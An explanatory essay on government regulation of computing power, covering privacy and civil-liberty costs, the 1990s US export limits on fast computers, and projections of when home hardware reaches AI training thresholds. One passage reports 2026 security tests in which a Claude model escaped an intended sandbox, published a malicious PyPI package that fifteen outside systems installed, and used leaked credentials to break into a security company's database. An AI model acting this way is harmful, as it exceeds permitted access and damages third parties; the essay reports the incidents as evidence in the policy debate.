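# Government Regulation of Computing Power: Justification, Privacy and Civil-Liberty Limits

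## What compute rules are and which liberties they touch

Compute regulation controls artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that runs it. Compute, or computing power, refers to both the machines and the number of calculations they perform. A government may keep a register of advanced chips, require data centres to identify their largest customers, require companies to report when they train a very large AI model, or forbid anyone to own or run more than a set amount of hardware. Supporters want these powers because they expect the most capable AI systems to become dangerous, and because data centres are far easier to find than software. Critics answer that people also use computers to write, study, trade and keep secrets, and that a rule aimed at a few giant companies may come to cover individuals' machines as hardware and algorithms improve.

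### From a laptop to a data centre

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The size of a computing job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. The processors in phones, laptops and gaming computers can also run AI software, but they are not AI chips in this sense.

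AI uses compute at two stages, training and inference. In a training run, a developer passes enormous amounts of data through a model, and the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. But so many people use these models at once that inference still takes up most AI compute. The two stages look very different to a regulator because only a handful of companies carry out the largest training runs, at a small number of sites, while inference happens wherever people use AI.

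AI hardware varies enormously in computing power. The AI processor in a Copilot+ laptop must manage at least 40 trillion operations per second, according to Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025). One NVIDIA H100 chip performs about 990 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16-bit precision. (NVIDIA lists twice that, assuming the chip can skip many zeros in the data.) At the coarser 8-bit precision that makers usually use to quote laptop speeds, the H100 reaches about 2,000 trillion, as much as fifty laptops at the Copilot+ minimum. The largest AI data centre by computing power is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images and building permits, estimates that it has the computing power of 1.475 million H100s, which equals more than 70 million of those laptops. Its hardware can draw 1,246 megawatts,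 while the whole city of San Diego averages about 800, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied its main reporting duty to training runs above 10^26 FLOP. If an H100 chip does useful work at 30 percent of its top speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, one chip would need more than 10,000 years for a run of that size, while the Colossus 2 data centre would need less than three days using all its chips. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

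### Why regulators reach for hardware

An AI model has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is public. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute depends on hardware, which is physical, and Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties that follow from this or happen to go with it.

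Large-scale compute is detectable because it needs so much power and supporting infrastructure. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and requires cooling plant and permits. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can deny others its use, and a chip running one person's job cannot run another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Finally, very few firms make it. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A government can therefore influence nearly the whole supply through two or three of these companies.

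Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties make compute useful to a government for three things: seeing who is developing AI, steering resources towards some projects and away from others, and enforcing rules. There is also a liberty argument for regulating compute rather than the people who build AI. Sastry and colleagues accept that privacy and the freedoms of association and thought rightly limit how far a state may govern talent, whereas chips have no such rights. Data-centre AI chips also made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule confined to them would leave nearly all computers unaffected.

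The other half of *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* covers the dangers of regulating compute. Almost every part of modern life involves a computer, so monitoring computation can expose almost anything about a person. Companies that report to a regulator risk leaks of trade secrets. Businesses could capture a central authority over compute, and officials could abuse its power. In their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues call compute governance a "double-edged sword" that governments can also use to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes, and they add that "some things are better ungoverned". The paper therefore proposes excluding small-scale and non-AI computing, using techniques that protect privacy, reserving compute controls for risks that justify action in advance, reviewing the rules at least every year, and writing safeguards such as judicial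 review into the law.

The paper sketches mechanisms, some of them speculative, and its nineteen authors disagree about which would be desirable at all. Several worked at OpenAI, which such rules would bind, and Heim and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious of this. The paper also acknowledges a gap in the argument from physical hardware, because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show which models run inside. To learn that, a government needs the owner to monitor customers and report on them, which creates the privacy problem. The four properties therefore support rules about the hardware itself, such as how much of it exists and who holds it, much better than they support rules about what people compute.

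### The danger offered as justification

Compute rules restrict people who have harmed nobody, whereas states usually respond to harmful conduct after it happens, through fines, damages or prison. Sastry and colleagues think such restrictions are defensible only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate, as with catastrophes and threats to national security. The justification therefore depends on whether advanced AI could cause harm on that scale, and its supporters can now cite events from 2026.

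Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, over the summer, models from four leading developers (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) got into real-world systems during security tests, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Anthropic published the most detailed account, covering four incidents. Testers had given its Claude models an exercise that required breaking into a target machine and retrieving hidden data. They told the models that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

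The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then replayed the episode from various points with clearer signs that the environment was real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task, and believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented the incidents. It also concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it supports a coordinated and verifiable slowing of frontier development. An outside party could hardly verify such a slowdown without some count of chips or computations.

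In September, Martin wrote that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing security fixes. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency said AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness.

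These events are good evidence that capable models can do real damage and that their makers do not fully control them, but they are weaker evidence for regulating compute in particular. A configuration error let the Claude models out, and the British agency traces the attackers' low costs to ready-made hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Sastry and colleagues admit that compute rules cannot reliably reach harm done with little hardware, and they cite researchers who removed the safety training from an openly available model with $200 and a single graphics processor. If compute rules help against such harms, they help earlier, while a developer is still training the most capable models and before copies spread. The argument for advance control also requires a catastrophe that cannot be compensated, and none of these incidents came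 near that. Supporters read them as early signs of such a catastrophe, though a critic can read them as security failures with ordinary remedies.

### A ladder of intrusion

Compute rules differ in how far they reach into what people do. They form a ladder of five rungs.

1. Counting chips. The authority knows how many AI chips exist and where they are. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which every AI chip would carry a unique identifier from the factory onwards. Epoch AI's estimates from satellite images are a rough version of the same thing, and they need no legal power at all.

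2. Identifying buyers and renters. Sellers of chips, or cloud providers (companies that rent out computing power in their data centres), must verify and record who their customers are, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The 2023 executive order called for such a check on foreign customers who rented enough compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP. At the prices of the time that would have cost them about $100 million.

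3. Usage records. These cover who computed, when and how much. A cloud provider already knows the number and type of chips a customer uses and for how many hours, because it bills for them. Traffic patterns add more: inference for the public needs a constant internet connection, while a training run mostly reads data stored on site, so an analyst can often tell one from the other without opening a file. A duty on cloud providers to report every training run above a certain size belongs here.

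4. Content. This means the data, code, prompts and models that a user processes. An inspector who examines a customer's training data or code to find out what a model is for is on this rung. Sastry and colleagues call naive monitoring of this kind "potentially disastrous" for privacy and human rights. They hope for cryptographic methods by which a regulator would receive as little as one bit of information, compliant or not. Such a system would fall between usage records and content, since a machine would check the computation and no official would see it.

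5. Limits on what people may own or run. A manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed only with a fixed number of others, so that nobody could join them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. More drastic designs include a chip that slows down or stops unless the regulator renews its licence, and a "start switch" for large training runs that several parties must operate together, on the model of the locks on nuclear weapons.

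### Which rung touches which liberty

Compute rules touch five liberties. The most obvious is privacy, which for companies overlaps with the protection of trade secrets. The second is property, because a person who buys a machine normally decides what it does. The third is expression, because people use computers to write, draw and program, and they publish models as well as texts, although whether the law treats a model as speech is a separate question. The fourth is freedom of inquiry, which is the freedom to investigate something without first asking permission. The fifth, protection from concentrated power, differs from the others because it concerns everyone, including people who own no chips. Whoever can watch or switch off a society's computing holds a great deal of power over that society.

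| Rung | Liberties it touches | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Counting chips | Property, lightly; privacy, if individuals must register | Owners declare what they hold and where |
| 2. Identifying buyers and renters | Privacy; inquiry | Nobody can obtain compute covered by the rule anonymously, for research or anything else |
| 3. Usage records | Privacy; protection from concentrated power | Officials can follow the timing and size of projects, and the stored records attract thieves |
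| 4. Content | Privacy, expression and inquiry, all heavily; protection from concentrated power | Officials could read drafts, questions and unfinished research, and people who know this may hold back |
| 5. Limits on owning or running | Property; inquiry; expression; protection from concentrated power | Owners need permission for what they could otherwise do, and the holder of the permit or switch gains leverage over them |

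The ladder ranks harm only roughly. A networking limit built into a chip at the factory is on the top rung, but while it somewhat restricts property rights and freedom of inquiry, it barely affects privacy because nobody needs to monitor the owner afterwards. Most other limits require the measures on the lower rungs. An authority that caps the size of training runs has to know who holds the chips and how they use them, and if users can disguise one kind of work as another, it will be tempted to inspect content too.

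The number of people a rule covers also matters. An identity check on customers who spend $100 million on cloud computing affects a few large companies, which have lawyers and publish accounts. Checking every buyer of a gaming computer would be the same kind of rule, but it would affect millions of private people.

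## Export limits on fast computers that home machines overtook

Ordinary computers have already overtaken one US compute threshold, meaning an amount of computation or hardware above which a legal duty applies. From the early 1990s, the Commerce Department required companies to get a licence to export computers above a set speed to certain countries. The policy came out of the Cold War, when Western governments worked together through a Paris committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The United States kept the policy after CoCom ended in 1994 because officials feared that China, Russia, India and others would use American machines to design nuclear weapons and missiles.

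### What the speed figure measured

The limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated a computer's rating from its processor's design, chiefly the clock rate, without timing any real job. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, explains that the rating left out the speed of memory and of the connections between components. Actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The limit that caused the trouble in 1999, 2,000 MTOPS, is two billion operations per second. The minimum for a Copilot+ laptop is 20,000 times that, though it counts simpler operations.

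McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress's research service, trace the limit back to 1992, when Commerce required a licence for any exported computer above 195 MTOPS. It raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 it divided the world into four tiers:

- Tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia and other close allies) needed no licence at any speed.
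- Tier 2 (most of Latin America and Africa and much of Asia) needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 (50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel) had two limits, 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones and weapons laboratories.
- Tier 4 (Iran, Iraq, North Korea and a few others) could buy practically nothing of the kind.

Exporters who needed a licence applied to the Department of Commerce, and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy helped review the applications. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), a licence typically specified where the computer had to be kept and how the buyer could use it, and American officials were supposed to visit and check. In China, the government decided when these visits could take place, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. Harold Johnson of GAO told senators, in the Senate Committee on Governmental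 Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), that a visit could establish where a computer was but not what it did. Finding that out meant examining the machine's internal data, which he called "very costly and intrusive".

### The limits beside the desktops

The table shows the limits for Tier 3, the subject of nearly all the argument. The limits come from McLoughlin and Fergusson, who also give the desktop speeds for 2004. The speeds for 1999 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), and the speed for 2000 comes from GAO's report of that year. The 2006 rating is Apple's own, from *Export Compliance*, its list for exporters. A dash means these documents give no rating for an ordinary desktop that year.

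| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Ordinary desktop of the time (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195, before the tiers existed | – |
| 1994 | 1,500, before the tiers existed | – |
| January 1996 | 7,000 civilian; 2,000 military | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 civilian, at once; 6,500 military, from January 2000 | 1,710 (733 MHz Pentium III); 2,469 (400 MHz G4) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | – |
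| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 3,000 to 4,000 (fastest mass-market chip) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | – |
| 2004 (no change) | 190,000 | 6,000 to 12,000 |
| 2006 | New unit, the weighted teraflop | 0.0018 weighted teraflops (2.0 GHz iMac) |

Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every year. Desktops improved more slowly, doubling every two to three years between 1999 and 2004, so the gap widened. In the summer of 1999 the new civilian limit was about seven times the rating of a good Pentium, and by 2004 the limit was 16 to 32 times that of a new desktop. The limits were so far above home machines because officials set them with multiprocessor office servers in mind. They based the 1999 civilian limit of 12,300 on a server with eight Intel chips that they expected on the market in mid-2000.

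Only the lower limit, the 2,000 MTOPS of 1996, ever caught a popular personal computer.

### Apple's "weapon"

Apple introduced the Power Mac G4 in August 1999 and used the export rules to advertise it. Its television commercial showed the machine surrounded by tanks. Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes the narrator as saying that "a personal computer has been classified as a weapon by the US government" and reports that he called Pentium PCs harmless. Steve Jobs told audiences that there were more than 50 countries to which the company could not export the G4.

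The slowest G4, at 2,469 MTOPS, did exceed the export threshold. The Pentium III fell below it, although a 700 MHz chip from AMD also exceeded it, at 2,130. The law treated the G4 as a dual-use good, meaning a civilian product with possible military uses, rather than as a weapon. The Commerce Department's rules for such goods did not forbid Apple to sell it to civilians in the 50 countries. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in force that autumn, set different requirements for different buyers.

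Apple could sell a G4 without a licence to a customer in Paris or Tokyo. It could do the same in Hong Kong or Cape Town, where the Tier 2 limit was by then 20,000 MTOPS. Civilians in Moscow or Shanghai could also buy one without a licence, but Apple first had to notify Commerce, giving almost everything a licence application would have contained. Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, Apple had to apply for a licence. Apple also had to report the shipment afterwards. Only sales to military buyers and weapons programmes in those countries needed a licence from the start.

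For a supercomputer worth millions, such a notice is a minor burden. The bureau estimated that the paper form took 45 minutes. For a desktop on a shop shelf, it is close to a ban, because the seller has to know each buyer in advance and wait. That probably explains why an Associated Press report, reprinted in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), described Apple as "unable to market" the G4 in more than 50 countries until January. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) mistakenly blamed Washington for the machine's absence from a launch in Hong Kong, where its rating was about an eighth of the limit.

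American buyers had no duties at all. They could own as many G4s as they liked and run anything on them.

### Why the relief came late

*Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999) records the White House's announcement on 1 July that the President was raising the limits. Podesta predicted that by the autumn a mail-order laptop costing a few thousand dollars would pass 2,000 MTOPS. Daley held up a PlayStation that the old rules would have controlled, and said that the supercomputers of 1993 were now weaker than the most common laptops.

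Part of that rise could not take effect for six months because of a 1997 law. The 1996 reform had left exporters to judge whether a customer was military. In 1997 it emerged that a Russian nuclear weapons centre had obtained 16 IBM computers and a Chinese military institute a Sun Microsystems machine, all without licences. Congress responded in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, enacted that November, which created the advance notice requirement for Tier 3 sales above 2,000 MTOPS. The President could raise that threshold only after sending Congress a written justification and waiting 180 days. Clinton sent his on 26 July 1999, the G4 reached the market during the waiting period, and the threshold rose to 6,500 MTOPS on 23 January 2000.

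Podesta thought a six-month delay "probably unwarranted" in such a fast-moving field and asked for one month. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing in 2000, worried that at some point a shorter review would amount to no congressional oversight at all. Congress settled on 60 days. The notice level of 28,000 MTOPS announced in August 2000 was still subject to the old six-month wait and took effect on 28 February 2001, according to Commerce's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). The next increase needed only the shorter wait, and *High Performance Computer Export*, a Commerce page of 2001, dates it to 20 March. The 28,000 MTOPS level was therefore in use for less than three weeks.

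The Commerce Department raised limits faster when no waiting period applied. In July 1999 it raised its separate limit for processors sold on their own from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS because such chips were in almost every personal and business computer, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revised Microprocessor Rules* (1999). In November it raised the limit again, to 3,500 MTOPS (Bureau of Export Administration, 1999).

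To end this cycle, industry wanted the limit to adjust automatically, and GAO's 2000 report lists several ways to do this. For instance, Commerce could have set the limit at some multiple of the speed of the fastest mass-produced chip, or required licences only for machines powerful enough to enter the public ranking of the world's 500 fastest. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, opposed any automatic formula at the July briefing and wanted people to judge every six months what the new speeds meant for security. An official quoted by GAO similarly objected that an index based on sales would measure the market but not the danger.

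### GAO's case against the justifications

When officials did make decisions, they were already following the market. The 1998 act required each justification to cover whether foreign suppliers offered computers of the newly freed speeds, what military uses such machines had, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO found in 1999 that the President's report had omitted the effect on security. The report mainly argued that computers below the new limits were so "widely available" as to be "uncontrollable", but GAO found that nobody had defined either term. Commerce replied that the terms required judgement. The Defense Department expected firms to produce millions of servers with four and eight processors, but the industry forecast that Defense and Commerce had used put sales for 2000 at about 550,000 four-processor servers and under 200,000 eight-processor servers.

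GAO's later reviews were harsher. In 2000 it counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit. The President's August report had covered 22 of them. The 2002 increase to 190,000 MTOPS rested on a prediction that ten named companies would soon be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium chips. GAO contacted the companies and found that only Unisys was selling them. Officials had taken the prediction from the computer industry, whose letter had prompted the government's review of the limit.

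GAO's 2000 report, however, called the whole system ineffective because anyone could link cheap, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. Such clusters had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit. If so, raising the limit gave buyers little they could not already build, as the State Department argued in 2002. GAO replied by citing a Defense Department analysis that found clusters could not match a single powerful machine. Both arguments have some force, since clusters were easy to build but laborious to run. GAO did establish that nobody in government had worked out which computing speeds mattered to security.

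Computers may have had significant military uses at any speed, and the President's 1999 report conceded that it was impossible to set a limit below which they had none. Hamre told reporters that the biggest machines available for designing the stealth fighter had run at the equivalent of about 100 MTOPS, and that a weaker computer could do the same work by running for longer. The government had first based the limit on which computers it thought were dangerous, but eventually based it on which ones it could still hope to control.

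By then few experts defended MTOPS as a unit. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser group of exporting countries that had replaced CoCom, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance. It counts only additions and multiplications of 64-bit numbers and expresses them in weighted teraflops, or trillions per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson report the complaint that the change merely replaced one relative measure of speed with another. The issue was settled for home computers, though. Apple's list of November 2006 shows that no Mac needed a licence except for embargoed countries and North Korea. Adjusted peak performance is still in use, and Apple now certifies that all its computers are below 15 weighted teraflops.

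### What carries over to rules at home

People who fear that compute rules will creep into private life can fairly cite this history. A threshold chosen in 1996 to restrain weapons laboratories covered a graphic designer's desktop in under four years, without anyone extending the rule. Stopping that spread took a willing President, a formal report, half a year's wait and an industry with money at stake. Podesta estimated that leaving the rules alone would cost nearly $4 billion in lost sales over four years. A domestic threshold written as a fixed number would also spread to ordinary machines unless someone acted to stop it.

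Later events support the other side. The government repeatedly raised the limit, each time by more than desktops required, and its own auditors complained that it did so too readily. The practical reason, according to Hamre, was that officials can certify the use of a product that sells ten units a month, but not of one that sells 100,000. That constraint does not depend on officials' goodwill, and a domestic regulator would face it too, at least while checking takes human effort. The experts GAO consulted in 2000 had already considered tagging exported computers and monitoring them remotely. They expected customers to object on privacy grounds and users to tamper with the devices, and they doubted that monitoring could show what a computer was being used for. Cheaper and better automatic monitoring would weaken the constraint.

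The export limits applied to companies shipping goods abroad, so the government never needed to know what computers Americans had at home. The fact that it didn't search homes is therefore not a sign of restraint, and the export limits are no evidence either way about searches and surveillance at home. A domestic cap on ownership would require the government to know what people own. The dates when home computers passed the export limits in the 1990s also don't carry over directly to AI thresholds. MTOPS measured how fast one machine could run, while the main AI thresholds count all the operations in a training run, a total that a home computer reaches much later, if at all.

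The government's reason for relaxing the export limits is the hardest part of this history to apply to other limits on computing power. In 1999 it accepted that the computers it was freeing from control had military uses, but it freed them because they were widely available. A regulator who believes that a widely available machine could help cause a catastrophe would treat that availability as a reason to control it. Better algorithms would give the regulator a further reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach a given ability with less computation. The export limits never came under pressure to be lowered for that reason. A House committee under Christopher Cox proposed lower limits for China in 1999, but as a penalty if Beijing refused inspections.

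## How soon today's thresholds would reach home computers

A desktop computer exceeded the 1996 export limits in under four years. Several people have argued in print that home computers will also reach today's AI thresholds, a prediction that can largely be checked with arithmetic.

In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (2023), an interview with Sastry's co-author, host Rob Wiblin worries that training algorithms are becoming so efficient that work which once took a supercomputer could soon run on a home computer. The published summary gives "only a decade or two" before that happens, after which tracking every dangerous collection of hardware would be "both impractical and invasive". Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that a ban on advanced training gets harder to enforce each year as hardware becomes cheaper and smaller, and that a global government strong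 enough to enforce it could turn into a permanent tyranny. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, thinks an indefinite ban would probably require a worldwide police state. Muffett, in *Two thoughts on the Future of AI Regulation, Part 2*, expects a more mundane law that limits how many teraflops anyone may have at home, with registration and a tax above the limit.

Together, these writers' points form a stronger argument than any of them makes alone. The case for a compute threshold is that a model with certain abilities could cause a catastrophe, and that building one takes, for example, about 10^26 FLOP. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10^24, the same case justifies regulating runs of that size and, as the requirement keeps falling, runs small enough for a gaming computer. The rule could expand this way without anyone acting in bad faith. A government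 that accepted the original reason would eventually have to inspect private machines or admit that its rule no longer protected anyone.

Some supporters of strict controls accept much of this. *The Closing Window* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, lists the spread of hardware and continued algorithmic progress among the developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

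The worry combines three predictions: more models will cross a fixed threshold each year, cheaper hardware will bring that threshold within reach of a home computer, and better algorithms will force regulators to lower it. These three changes happen at very different speeds.

### More models over the same number

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models, made by a dozen companies, that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The list ends around the middle of 2025. Of these models, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4 may have fallen short, since its range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Another 22 models might belong on the list. Developers often keep their figures private, and Epoch AI rates the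 estimates in its *AI Models* database as accurate only to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

The number of models above today's thresholds should grow fast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. (A notable model is one that set a record, cost over a million dollars, or attracted many users or citations.) The projection for 2030 is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) assumes that the total compute devoted to AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that the share used for training will be divided among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. It projects 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90 percent interval, 45 to 148) and 165 above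 10^25 (103 to 306).

The number of models above a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, has already grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, plus 94 more that had probably crossed it.

This first prediction is therefore sound, and a regulator staffed for a handful of developers would soon be overwhelmed. But the prediction is about the number of company models, and a private person can learn very little from that about their own computer.

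A rising threshold would also solve the problem. Kumar and Manning expect that a rule covering only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far would catch 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* recommends raising the threshold slowly so that only a few of the largest developers have to comply. The EU's AI Act allows updates to its threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the Act has no automatic formula for them.

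On present trends, home computers would never reach a threshold tied to the largest training run, because the threshold would rise faster than home computers improve. Epoch AI estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In its central scenario, it expects shortages of power and chips to slow the growth of investment to 20 percent a year after 2030. Each dollar would still buy about 1.3 times as much computing speed every year, so the largest runs would grow by a factor of nearly 1.6 a year (1.2 × 1.3), while the computing speed a household could buy on a fixed budget would grow by a factor of 1.3.

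### One gaming card against a fixed threshold

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card of 2025, performs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. If it ran day and night and did useful work at 40 percent of that speed, the middle of the 20 to 60 percent range that Epoch AI takes from past training runs, it would complete about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take it about 40,000 years.

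New cards will be faster. Let F be the threshold, C the computation that today's card completes in a year, and g the factor by which cards speed up annually. The wait until a single new card can do the whole run within a year is:

**years = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Belrose assumes that price-performance (speed per dollar) doubles every 2.5 years, as it did for graphics processors between 2006 and 2021. That makes g about 1.32 and gives 38 years for the 10^26 threshold. Epoch AI's newer estimates fall on either side of that growth rate, with the speed of leading AI chips growing 1.4-fold a year (range 1.3 to 1.6) and their price-performance growing 1.3-fold. Price-performance is the better guide to what a household can afford.

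| Fixed threshold (FLOP) | Time one card needs today | Wait if g = 1.3 | Wait if g = 1.4 | Wait if g = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40,000 years | 40 years | 31 years | 23 years |
| 10^25 | 4,000 years | 32 years | 25 years | 18 years |
| 10^24 | 400 years | 23 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| 10^23 | 40 years | 14 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 10^22 | 4 years | 5 years | 4 years | 3 years |

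Because the formula uses a logarithm, most errors change the result only slightly. If the card did useful work at only 20 percent of its top speed, each date would arrive one doubling time later, or about two and a half years at the slowest growth rate. An error in the growth rate, g, matters far more, and no one can be sure that a rate will hold for 40 years. Epoch AI's figures also describe data-centre chips, and gaming cards may improve at a different pace.

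Smaller organisations would cross 10^26 long before households do. If the price of a run that size, roughly $100 million in 2023, falls in line with improvements in price-performance, it will be about $7 million after ten years and $500,000 after twenty, which a university department or a small company could pay.

The lower rows of the table matter because some proposals would set thresholds there. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify numbers. Those four would forbid training above levels between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, and three of them would license or monitor it from 10^22 or 10^25. The figure of 10^22 comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty. According to its notes, hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident, since such a run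 would occupy 16 H100s for about a week. That is reasonable for now, because an enthusiast with four gaming cards would have to train a model for a year to reach it. In ten years, at the slowest growth rate in the table, four new cards would need less than a month.

Some of the proposals also limit the speed of hardware directly, in FLOP per second, much as MTOPS limits did. The lowest limit is the draft treaty's 16 H100s, equal to about 80 of today's gaming cards. A single card would reach that speed in 13 to 17 years, and a home machine with eight cards would reach it in 7 to 9. The next lowest limit, 10^17 FLOP per second, equals 500 of today's cards, and a single card would reach it in 18 to 24 years.

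### When better algorithms pull the threshold down

Now suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor a every year, and that the regulator lowers the threshold to match. The card and the threshold then approach each other:

**years = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(a))**

If the threshold falls threefold each year and hardware improves 1.3-fold, a threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP comes within reach of a home card in just under eight years, at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms close four-fifths of the gap. The table gives the wait in years, again assuming g = 1.3.

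| Starting threshold (FLOP) | Fixed | Falls twofold a year | Falls threefold a year | Falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 40 | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| 10^25 | 32 | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Threefold a year is only a plausible middle value. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that language models double in efficiency every 8.4 months, or improve 2.7-fold a year. The 95 percent interval is 5.3 to 13 months, or 4.8-fold to 1.9-fold a year. Kembery also cites an earlier study of image recognition that found a slower rate. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI puts the range of existing estimates at 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year and considers the true pace poorly determined. A threshold falling from 10^26 would come within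 the card's reach in about twelve years at the slowest of these rates and about five and a half at the fastest.

Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level chosen. Those prices are for inference and also reflect cheaper hardware, so they are a poor guide to training. Some improvements also help mainly in very large training runs, so a rate of improvement measured at the frontier would overstate the benefit to someone with one graphics card.

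A different calculation gives some support to the middle column. Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years. That is about fourfold a year from hardware and algorithms together, nearly the same as 3 × 1.3. Kembery cautions that progress may hit an unknown ceiling. It could also speed up if the most capable models become able to find more efficient training methods.

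Regulators may not have to lower the threshold. In *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim argues that by the time amateurs can train a model that was once at the frontier, large companies and governments will have much better models to defend against it, so the old one may no longer be dangerous. He also expects most people to have little interest in misusing it. The argument about defense is plausible for cyberattacks, where a strong model can find and repair weaknesses before a weak one exploits them. It is less reassuring for any harm that is much easier to cause than to prevent.

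Heim's answer also assumes that the frontier keeps moving. Under a treaty that halts it, defenders would have no better model to rely on, and an amateur's model would catch up with theirs. A ban on a given ability therefore needs a threshold that falls as smaller machines become able to achieve it, whereas a reporting rule can stop covering old models as they become ordinary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the treaty body monitor medium-sized runs, partly to learn of algorithmic progress and adjust the thresholds.

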